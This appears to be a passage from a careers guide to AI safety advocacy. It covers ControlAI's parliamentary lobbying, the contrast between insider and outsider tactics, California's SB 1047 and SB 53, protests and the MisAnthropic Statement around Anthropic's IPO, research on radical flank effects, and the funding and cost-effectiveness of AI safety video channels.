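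The British statement asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so Canada's lower ratio doesn't mean Buteau is less persuasive than his British colleagues. It is also unclear how ControlAI counts party endorsements. Martin Champoux signed the Canadian statement on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. If the total of 40 includes them all, one party's decision may account for a good part of it.

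Buteau also had help in winning this support. Records from the House of Commons of Canada and the Senate of Canada show that Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, testified to committees of both houses. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found ControlAI, also testified to the Commons committee. ControlAI's founder, writing as Andrea (2026), lists himself and speakers from other groups, including the Future of Life Institute, among those who gave evidence. Members of the public can also write to their MP through ControlAI's website. A lawmaker who signed in the autumn might have heard from Buteau, seen Leahy at a hearing and received letters from voters, and might not know which of these persuaded them.

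The clearest result in Parliament so far is the hearings, which Andrea credits to ControlAI's work. Hearings put arguments on the public record and can prepare the way for a law, but the government does not have to act on them. Supporting a statement is much easier for an ordinary MP than voting against their party. ControlAI has had little contact with the people who set policy, at least in Britain. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one.

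ControlAI's allies nevertheless rate its British campaign very highly. An assessment by lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. lgonza declares a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI did better than Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had 125 supporters after 16 months, but 32 of them sat in devolved legislatures and nearly half the rest were peers, so fewer than 50 were MPs. The People's Pledge had a much easier start, though, because polls already showed that 61% of the public favoured a referendum.

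### The drawbacks

There are few openings, and many of those at new groups are for people with leadership experience. A group with a dozen staff may go a long time without needing another communications adviser. In a review commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, the researcher Michael Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's rough estimate, from LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy and had good reason to want more funding for advocates.

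Advocates also find it hard to know whether they achieved anything. 80,000 Hours notes that a bill can fail at a dozen points before becoming law, often for reasons no advocate controls. When a bill passes, several groups usually claim part of the credit. This uncertainty can be frustrating, and it can also make job applications harder, because employers such as PauseAI ask for examples of policies applicants have influenced. Applicants can often truthfully say only that they worked on a successful campaign.

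Most of the hostility is routine. ControlAI tells applicants to expect to hear "no" dozens of times. Some is more serious. 80,000 Hours warns that opponents may try to intimidate advocates, and OpenAI's subpoena to Encode meant a small group had to deal with a large company's lawyers.

Nobody appears to have measured burnout at these groups, but some of the jobs have features that make it likely. A typical day at ControlAI in Washington runs from morning emails to evening editing, and working with people who share one's fears about extinction can be stressful. In Canada, Buteau had no local colleague to share the work. 80,000 Hours advises people against this work if they would be unhappy with small steps forward, and says advocates should accept that they may never reach their goals.

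### Getting a first job

80,000 Hours suggested in May 2026 that people without relevant experience first spend a year in another job, such as legislative staffer, lobbyist or public relations officer. It considers work for a legislator or in the executive branch the most valuable preparation, followed by public relations and communications. Advocacy groups like to hire people who have worked in government and seen why an office supports one bill and ignores another. It also helps to work in government first, because moving from there into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse.

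Several advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants sometimes overestimate how much technical expertise they need. Another expert said, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." For applicants from research, a two-page brief that a busy aide will read may be a better work sample than a long paper.

People can get these jobs without first spending a year in a legislature. ControlAI's advertisements allow for applicants with no political experience, and Buteau came straight from a research institute. His case should encourage scientists who enjoy talking to strangers, but it may not be typical, because researchers who were bad at lobbying are less likely to write about their first year. People can also learn the necessary skills by working on other issues. 80,000 Hours suggests animal welfare campaigns, consumer groups such as the Public Interest Research Group, and the Electronic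 Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights.

People who can't afford to change jobs yet can volunteer for a local AI safety group or an election campaign, where they might phone voters or knock on doors. They can also visit Washington, London or a state capital for a few days and ask people who do the work to meet for coffee. Writing online also helps. Someone who wants to organise the public should try to reach a large audience, while someone who hopes to work for a legislator first should keep a professional tone, because the office will probably read their old posts.

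## Working with decision makers or pressing them from outside

Insider advocacy means influencing decisions through meetings, drafting and negotiation with the people who make them. Outsider advocacy means putting pressure on those people through protests, public campaigns, boycotts and media attention. A government affairs lead mostly does insider advocacy, while an organising director mostly does outsider advocacy.

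### How the daily work differs

| | Insider work | Outsider work |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A few dozen aides, officials or company staff | Thousands of voters, customers, employees and reporters |
| Tone | Polite, specific and fitted to the listener's priorities | Blunt, and simple enough for other people to repeat |
| Pace | Months of little visible change, then a rush before a deadline | Bursts around a news event, with recruiting in between |
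| Signs of success | A new clause, a changed vote, an official who calls for advice | Turnout, press coverage, cancelled subscriptions |
| Speaking in public | Guarded, especially about talks in progress | Much freer |
| Contacts after a few years | Legislative staff, officials, other lobbyists | Volunteers, organisers, journalists, allied movements |

Limits on public speech are probably the hardest part of insider work for people who joined because they were frightened. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that almost all the think tanks whose staff talked freely about extinction in private obscured the subject in public. CeSIA itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

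The author also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations. Most of them had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, but their text named no specific risk because they worried that officials who disagreed with one item would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, and then sent its own submission. The others may have been right about how officials would react, but an official who read only the joint letter would not have learned which risks worried its signers.

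Some insiders get round this by staying diplomatic themselves and inviting someone else to be blunt. AI Safety Connect runs large events alongside international AI summits, where policymakers have listened to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%.

Insider work is also repetitive. The CeSIA essay cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective persuasion methods tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour with a minister's adviser who has twenty other priorities may do no better. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AI with broadly human abilities or the loss of control over AI. The essay counts about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically.

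### Groups that do both

Many groups both work with decision makers and press them from outside. The Center for AI Safety lobbies Congress through its Action Fund, and the center organised the loudest public attack on Anthropic so far. Encode helped draft California's SB 53. In October 2026 its chief strategy officer, Nathan Calvin, challenged Anthropic on X over a leaked draft bill that the company had secretly circulated to US lawmakers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

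ControlAI is harder to place. The CeSIA essay credits it with writing the playbook for the "outsider game", but Samuel Buteau's work for it in Canada consisted largely of private briefings. A group's methods don't determine how radical its demands are. ControlAI uses an insider's methods to ask for a ban that no government has adopted, while a crowd outside a town hall may only want to know how much water a data centre will use. Someone considering a job with a campaign group should ask about both its methods and its demands, since a person who likes quiet meetings may still dislike defending a radical demand in them.

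Companies also do both. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against SB 53 and said they would prefer uniform federal rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to pay for Leading the Future's election advertisements.

### California's two bills

The best-documented example of insider advocacy on AI risk comes from California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode and the Secure AI Project helped get it through the legislature despite fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

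In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He then set up an expert panel, which recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours says the panel gave Wiener a template and political credibility for a second attempt. Wiener's office and the co-sponsoring groups had a placeholder bill ready by January 2025, three months after the veto.

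| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Required before release | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks |
| Penalties | Liability for certain serious harms | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Who must comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
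| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Wiener's side made most of the concessions. It gave up compulsory testing and the new liability before introducing the second bill, then limited the main duties to the largest companies and dropped outside audits to keep the bill moving. Newsom's office mostly stayed out until August 2025, when it stepped in to broker the final terms. Newsom signed the bill and said it struck the right balance.

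SB 53 focuses on the biggest developers even more than SB 1047 did, so it doesn't address the objection in Newsom's veto message that SB 1047 was too narrow. Advocates who took that message literally might have written a broader bill and lost again. The co-sponsors seem to have had a better idea of what Newsom would sign, and people usually learn that through the relationships that insiders spend their time building.

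It is less clear how good a bargain they struck. Companies had already promised to do much of what SB 53 requires, although a company can drop a promise more easily than it can ignore a law. SB 53 also influenced later laws, toward both weaker and stronger rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, which was weaker, and outsiders can cite this as proof that a weak law becomes the standard. Insiders can cite Illinois as proof that a weak law is a start, because its law of July 2026 included independent audits less than a year after California's advocates had given them up.

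SB 1047 was also a very public fight. Its coalition and much of its policy work carried over to SB 53, so the failed bill helped the later one pass sooner. Some advocates would add that the first bill made the second look moderate, though the experiments described below give little support for this.

### Protests and a boycott

Outsiders have mostly pressured AI companies, which are easier to picket than a legislative process. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), police arrested four people, including a cofounder of the group Stop AI, for blocking the front doors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside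 Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also mentions a protest in New York.

The protest got coverage on a day when reporters were already writing about Anthropic, but it did not disrupt the company's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public). The offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest ever, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

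Boycotts target a company's revenue. QuitGPT, which began in early 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It first objected to Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology, so people can support it without being concerned about AI risk.

The boycott grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. That figure is weak evidence of QuitGPT's influence, because people could have deleted the app after reading the news without hearing of the boycott. One day's uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost revenue, since deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription and some people will have come back.

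According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's employees pressed the company to strengthen the agreement's language against domestic surveillance, but experts still saw considerable room for surveillance in the deal. Employees probably have more influence than customers here, because OpenAI can lose many $20 subscriptions more easily than a few researchers whom a rival would quickly hire. A boycott may therefore work best when it embarrasses employees, though nobody seems to have measured whether QuitGPT did.

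### The statement against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

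The signers hold remarkably different views. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. The statement's wording helps explain how both could sign. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". An accelerationist can take this to mean that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors, which is what Leading the Future's supporters say. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety made almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Some signers also lead or founded other AI companies, so they may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic.

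A coalition this broad couldn't easily agree on a demand, and the statement doesn't contain a specific one. The signers ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they name no bill to pass and no policy to restore, so it's hard to say what would count as success. The protesters' demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement was much clearer, although Verdon would never have signed it.

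Anthropic had responded to most of these criticisms earlier in the year. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will slow down or strengthen safeguards. According to Futurism, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's criticism by describing a "race to the top", in which a company that builds advanced AI responsibly raises the standard for the others.

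Much of this dispute depends on what other companies would do if Anthropic stopped. If they carried on at the same speed, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing and gain little time. If Anthropic's progress is helping to drive them, its presence speeds up the race. Advocates are divided over this. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Supporters of the second approach would probably see the statement as an attack on the wrong company.

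The statement does not seem to have deterred investors, given the record sale the next day. But the offering was almost complete when the statement appeared, and many buyers had already read warnings about catastrophic risk in Anthropic's prospectus. Any effect on recruitment or on legislators' trust in the company would take longer to show.

### What research says about radical groups

Activists who know they are unpopular often argue that they help their movement's moderates. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for any change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more radical ones. A radical group might raise that support by making moderates look reasonable by comparison, or lower it by making the whole movement look dangerous.

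*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. The experiments covered the animal rights and climate movements and had 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. The experiments varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, and whether it had radical aims.

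Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect, so the experiments offer little support for the idea that SB 1047 helped SB 53 by proposing stricter requirements. But a governor negotiating with a senator is in a very different position from someone reading descriptions on a screen.

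The radical group itself may lose support. In earlier experiments, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protest tactics made people less supportive of the movements using them. Together, the two papers suggest that a group blocking a doorway could suffer most of the backlash while a group with a lobbyist benefits.

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects. In November 2022, its members disrupted traffic for several days by climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends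 of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

That increase of 2.6 percentage points equals about 37 people in the sample. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and the UN's COP27 climate conference took place at the same time. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to environmental groups for unrelated reasons. Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence than comparing two separate polls, but it doesn't remove that problem. The result does count against the claim that disruptive protests always damage a movement's moderates.

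These findings only partly apply to AI. Most British adults already knew about climate change, and many had heard of Friends of the Earth, so they could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. Few people could name a moderate AI safety group. The CeSIA essay counts roughly 45 non-technical organisations in AI safety governance, compared with 3,907 nongovernmental observers admitted to the UN climate process. If the first AI safety group someone hears about is one whose members have been arrested, they have no moderate group to compare it with.

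The effect also depends on different groups taking different roles. Friends of the Earth could benefit from the contrast because it took no part in the gantry protest. When the Center for AI Safety publishes an attack on Anthropic, congressional aides are unlikely to think better of its Action Fund by comparison, because they will see the two as one organisation. Groups that combine insider and outsider work may save on rent and staff but lose this advantage.

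Both studies also measured public opinion. Insiders worry mainly about a few hundred aides and officials, who know the groups by name and may remember which ones embarrassed their boss. Radical groups could raise public support for AI regulation and still make it harder to get access to those aides and officials.

### What each side says about the other

Insiders say that loud campaigns lose them meetings. 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can reduce other groups' access or credibility, because legislators and their staff have so little time. The CeSIA author admits that officials invite the think tank into technical and diplomatic discussions partly because it seems serious, and says that groups known purely for advocacy hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions.

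Insiders also fear that AI safety will become one party's cause. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks this has begun. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that money going to opposing camps had polarised the field. She said this left policymakers to embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. Her criticism applies to well-funded insiders as well as protesters.

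Being polite hasn't protected insiders from attack, however. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had been negotiating a transparency bill. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, a phrase that makes little distinction between lobbyists and protesters. Many accelerationists see the two groups as part of the same campaign. Loud tactics may make the hostility worse, but it would not disappear if the protests stopped.

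Outsiders accuse insiders of understating the danger. When Yoshua Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, ControlAI's Connor Leahy called it "disheartening" that the update left out superintelligence, extinction and loss of control. The full report did discuss loss of control when it came out a few months later. Written submissions to a UN consultation on AI support Leahy's complaint better. Of 1,534 submissions, only 15 used the word "superintelligence" and one used "takeover". A broader count found that about 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, so some organisations may have been describing the problem in milder words.

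Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now criticises it, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. This is a particular risk for advocates who work with companies, because their best contacts may also be friends, former colleagues or possible employers.

The outsiders' other complaint is that insiders win too little, too slowly. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this argument against Amodei, who wants transparency laws first because they would give legislators the evidence for stricter rules later. But he also expects "powerful AI" within a year or two. SB 53 alone took most of a year to go from placeholder bill to signature, and stricter rules would need further legislation, which might come too late if Amodei's forecast is right. Someone who expects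 such systems in 15 years has much less reason to object to his plan.

Both sides use the imbalance in lobbying to support their case. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to the CeSIA essay. An outsider would conclude that advocates can't win by holding meetings and need voters behind them, while an insider would say that advocates shouldn't waste any of the few meetings they get.

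Insiders have achieved more concrete results so far. They helped pass laws in several states, while protesters and boycotters have not yet stopped a company from building anything. Outsiders have done more to get the subject noticed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge in public attention after Coxon resigned in September, and that attention grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon drew that attention partly because he had worked inside the companies.

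The CeSIA author suggests that the field should have separate groups for working with decision makers and pressing them from outside, as older policy fields do. That seems sensible, and the radical flank research mildly supports it. The approach would work better if both groups wanted the same thing. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons got hundreds of organisations to make one demand, a ban. A legislator who hears from several AI safety groups in the same week may get requests for audits, chip security and an end to superintelligence research.

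### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Substack. That book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

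People who agree with Lehane argue that if campaigners keep telling the public that a few named executives are about to kill everyone, someone will eventually treat violence as self-defence. Campaigners reply that they cannot keep quiet about a danger they believe is real just because a stranger might commit a crime in response. They can also point out that AI companies describe the danger in similar terms. Anthropic, for example, told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

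Well-known figures in the movement reject violence outright. According to 80,000 Hours, Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz have both written that only lawful means can prevent dangerous superintelligence. 80,000 Hours itself calls violence for the cause immoral and ineffective, and historical evidence supports the claim that it is ineffective. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, found that nonviolent protests tended to help the Democrats, who were more supportive of civil rights. It estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

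Violence over AI can have motives other than fear of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reports that someone shot at an Indianapolis city councillor's house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" after the councillor had voted for a data centre. Softer language about superintelligence would probably not have prevented this attack.

Campaigners disagree more about peaceful lawbreaking. 80,000 Hours condemns both violence and breaking the law for AI advocacy. Its position on lawbreaking would cover the four people who blocked Anthropic's doors, but Stop AI treats such blockades as part of its work. Anyone joining a protest group should find out beforehand whether it expects people to risk arrest, who would pay for a lawyer, and whether staff may refuse.

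## Making a living from videos, podcasts and newsletters

People who want the public to hear about AI risk can start a YouTube channel, podcast or newsletter and decide for themselves what to say, without joining a protest or campaign group. But most AI safety channels don't earn enough from their audiences to cover their costs, so the people who run them live on grants, savings or a salary from a nonprofit.

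### What advertising and sponsors pay

YouTube pays creators a share of the revenue from ads on their videos, and it shows more ads during longer videos. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), an article about what AI safety videos cost, one creator reported earning about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one.

At those rates, a creator needs 14 million to 25 million views a year to earn $100,000 before expenses. One who spends $100,000 a year making the videos would need 29 million to 50 million views to have $100,000 left.

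Very few people who cover AI risk get near these numbers. Veronica Hylak's channel had about 400,000 views in early 2026, according to Singh's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026). At $4 to $7 per 1,000 views, those would be worth $1,600 to $2,800. Even a very popular video may lose money. 80,000 Hours spent $126,000 on the first video for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The video had passed 10 million views by May 2026, but advertising at the same rates would have brought in $40,000 to $70,000.

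The same creator estimated that a sponsorship is usually worth five to ten times as much as the advertising, or $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. A creator who sold a sponsorship on every video could therefore make $100,000 from 1.4 million to 3.3 million views. The range is wide because sponsors care who is watching. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, can charge sponsors a lot because billionaires and talented students follow his podcast. Trading firms advertise on such shows to find recruits.

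Short videos on TikTok and similar platforms earn 10 to 100 times less per view than longer videos, from both advertisers and sponsors. Someone who made only short videos would need at least 140 million views to earn $100,000 from advertising alone, or at least 14 million if every video had a sponsor.

### The arithmetic of a paid newsletter

A newsletter writer needs far fewer people, because each subscriber pays much more. Suppose a writer charges $100 a year, and the newsletter platform and the card company keep 13%. Each subscriber then brings in $87, so earning $100,000 a year takes about 1,150 subscribers. If 5% of readers pay, the writer needs a mailing list of 23,000. If only 2% pay, the writer needs 57,500. These round numbers are illustrative, and a specialist whose readers can expense the subscription might charge several times as much.

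The writer also has to replace subscribers who cancel, which takes about 345 new ones a year if 30% leave annually. But a newsletter costs little to produce, so most of the $100,000 is pay.

A paywall limits how many people a writer can inform, so many writers make most issues free and ask readers to pay for extras or out of goodwill. This probably lowers the share of readers who pay.

Writers can get some training through a programme for bloggers run by Roots of Progress, a nonprofit that promotes technological progress. Its latest round took 42 people from nearly 400 applicants, according to its *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026). That acceptance rate, more than one in ten, is much higher than the Tarbell Fellowship's. AI is only one of the subjects the fellows cover, along with housing, ageing and public health.

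### What the best-known channels cost

In September 2025, the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch and his colleague Austin Chen asked creators what they had spent. The table shows the figures Abramovitch reported in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025).

| Channel | What it makes | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Species | Long explainers by Drew Spartz | About $200,000 | All its videos, including $100,000 for a year of Spartz's time |
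| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | $4,395,132 | All its grants and spending |
| AI in Context | Cinematic documentaries | $126,000 | One video, including $75,200 of staff time |
| Cognitive Revolution | Long interviews by Nathan Labenz | $750,000 | Two years, including Labenz's time |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | Technical explainers by Robert Miles | About $1 million | Abramovitch's guess for ten years' work |

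Cognitive Revolution recovered about $500,000 of its costs, mostly from sponsors. The others relied much more on donors or on their makers' own money. Rational Animations got about $2.8 million from Coefficient Giving and $400,000 from the charitable fund of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Most people in the field name Miles first when asked about AI safety videos. He paid for his early videos himself. He recalls asking for about $40,000 in 2018 to cover a year, and thinks he has received only about $300,000 in total, writing, "Apparently I am not good at asking for money." Most of the money seems to have come from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, so a beginner today could not use the same source.

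Smaller grants still exist. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the podcast *The Inside View*, got $2,000 a week through Manifund to post clips about AI on TikTok. That would come to about $104,000 over a full year, but grants like this usually run for weeks or months.

These channels have grown since then but remain small by YouTube's standards. In 2026 AI Species had about 300,000 subscribers and Siliconversations, an animation channel, had 150,000. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* lists Siliconversations among the channels funded by the Future of Life Institute. Lethal Intelligence had 162,000 subscribers in March, according to *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* (2026). AI in Context gained roughly 250,000 subscribers from its first two videos. Veritasium, a general science channel that AI safety groups have approached about collaborating, has more than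 20 million, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

### Salaried jobs on a channel

Some organisations pay people to make videos and podcasts, which removes most of the financial risk. 80,000 Hours is the largest such employer in AI safety. Early in 2026 it had four people working on video and was expanding its podcast team from seven to ten, according to its *Half-year update* (2026). The pay figures below come from job advertisements collected by Koehler (2026) and by De Santis (2026) in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*.

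| Job | Programme | Advertised | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations partner to the host | AI in Context | May 2026 | $125,000 to $145,000 a year |
| Writing support, part-time | AI in Context | May 2026 | $30 to $60 an hour |
| Executive assistant, part-time | AI in Context | May 2026 | $40 to $80 an hour |
| Producer | 80,000 Hours Podcast | August 2026 | £93,000 to £113,000 a year in London |
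| Production coordinator | 80,000 Hours Podcast | August 2026 | £78,000 to £84,000 a year in London |

A podcast producer researches guests, helps the hosts prepare, edits interviews for content, and chooses titles and thumbnails. 80,000 Hours would consider someone who knows AI well and has good editorial judgement, or someone from the media who wants to move into AI.

The team behind AI in Context says scriptwriting is the main limit on how many videos it can make. But it offered less pay for writing support than for an executive assistant, perhaps because the writer mainly helps the host, Aric Floyd, with his scripts. By the spring of 2026 it planned to have Floyd, its director and an outside writer work on separate scripts at the same time. Good scriptwriters who don't want to appear on camera have a better chance here than they might expect.

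People who do want to appear on camera could contact John Leaver, who runs several technology channels, including Digital Engine, and often looks for presenters.

### A formula for comparing channels

Donors who pay for videos want to know which channels are worth the money. Abramovitch and Chen took GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good they do per dollar, as their model. They proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, a minute of watched video weighted by who watches, how well the message comes across and how far the funder agrees with it. A channel's score is:

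(views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. When creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video.

Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people who have more influence or money or are at a turning point in their career. Abramovitch suggested income as a rough guide, which would give an average American a score of about 7.

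Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video. A video has a fidelity of 0.5 if someone would swap two minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video.

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the funder wants viewers to hear. A funder who mainly wants people to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause, and −1 to one that calls for faster development. An accelerationist could use the same formula and give most of these channels a negative score.

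For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of videos on Miles's own channel. He rated the audience at 12, and fidelity is 1 because Miles sets the standard. If alignment is also 1, the channel has 379 million quality-adjusted minutes, or 379 per dollar at an estimated cost of $1 million.

Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that a dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes of viewing, and that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about as much per dollar.

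The gap shrinks if the 8 minutes are weighted for audience. Abramovitch suggested tripling the Super Bowl figure, to 24 minutes, because its audience is mostly American. The good channels then do about 6 to 12 times better, rather than 19 to 38 times. The advertising figures also leave out the cost of making whatever the advertisement shows, and including it would widen the gap again.

According to Abramovitch, the best value came from channels that earn some of their own money, such as AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. The result for channels that earn money is partly due to his method of subtracting a channel's revenue from its cost. This reduced Cognitive Revolution's cost from $750,000 to $250,000 and tripled its score. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, however few people watched it. Donors can therefore learn little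 from such a score about what another donation would achieve, though it is reasonable for them to prefer channels that need less help.

### How much the scores depend on the inputs

The creators on the list quickly objected. Trazzi said that Abramovitch's figure for his TikTok viewing time was about ten times too low, and that the cost should be $8,000 instead of $24,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389.

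Abramovitch rejected the lower cost. He counted all 13 weeks Trazzi had worked at $2,000 a week, including those the grant had not paid for. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. That seems right, since few people can work unpaid for long. At a cost of $26,000, Trazzi's 4.15 million minutes come to 160 per dollar.

All three figures appear to be raw minutes, although Trazzi first described the 389 as quality-adjusted. The weights matter even more. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1, which cuts their figure from 160 to 16, below that of a Super Bowl advertisement. Trazzi's weights multiply to about 1, so the clips stay among the good channels. A donor who trusted Abramovitch's weights would reject an application that a donor who trusted Trazzi's would probably fund.

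Miles also thought his score was too low. He had received much less than $1 million, and Abramovitch had left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that the two errors together understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The missing videos account for a factor of about four. The rest depends on whether his years of unpaid work should count as a cost, as they would under the rule Abramovitch applied to Trazzi.

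Miles's audience rating of 12 is also weakly supported. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. But he found roughly 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco workspace run by Manifund, or at a local social evening. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many careers the other channels have changed. Trazzi pointed out that Miles had been making these videos longer than anyone else.

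The researcher Michael Dickens questioned the use of minutes as a measure, because he suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. He re-ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while AI in Context had 36 and Rational Animations had 5. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a one-minute video. He thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and said he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

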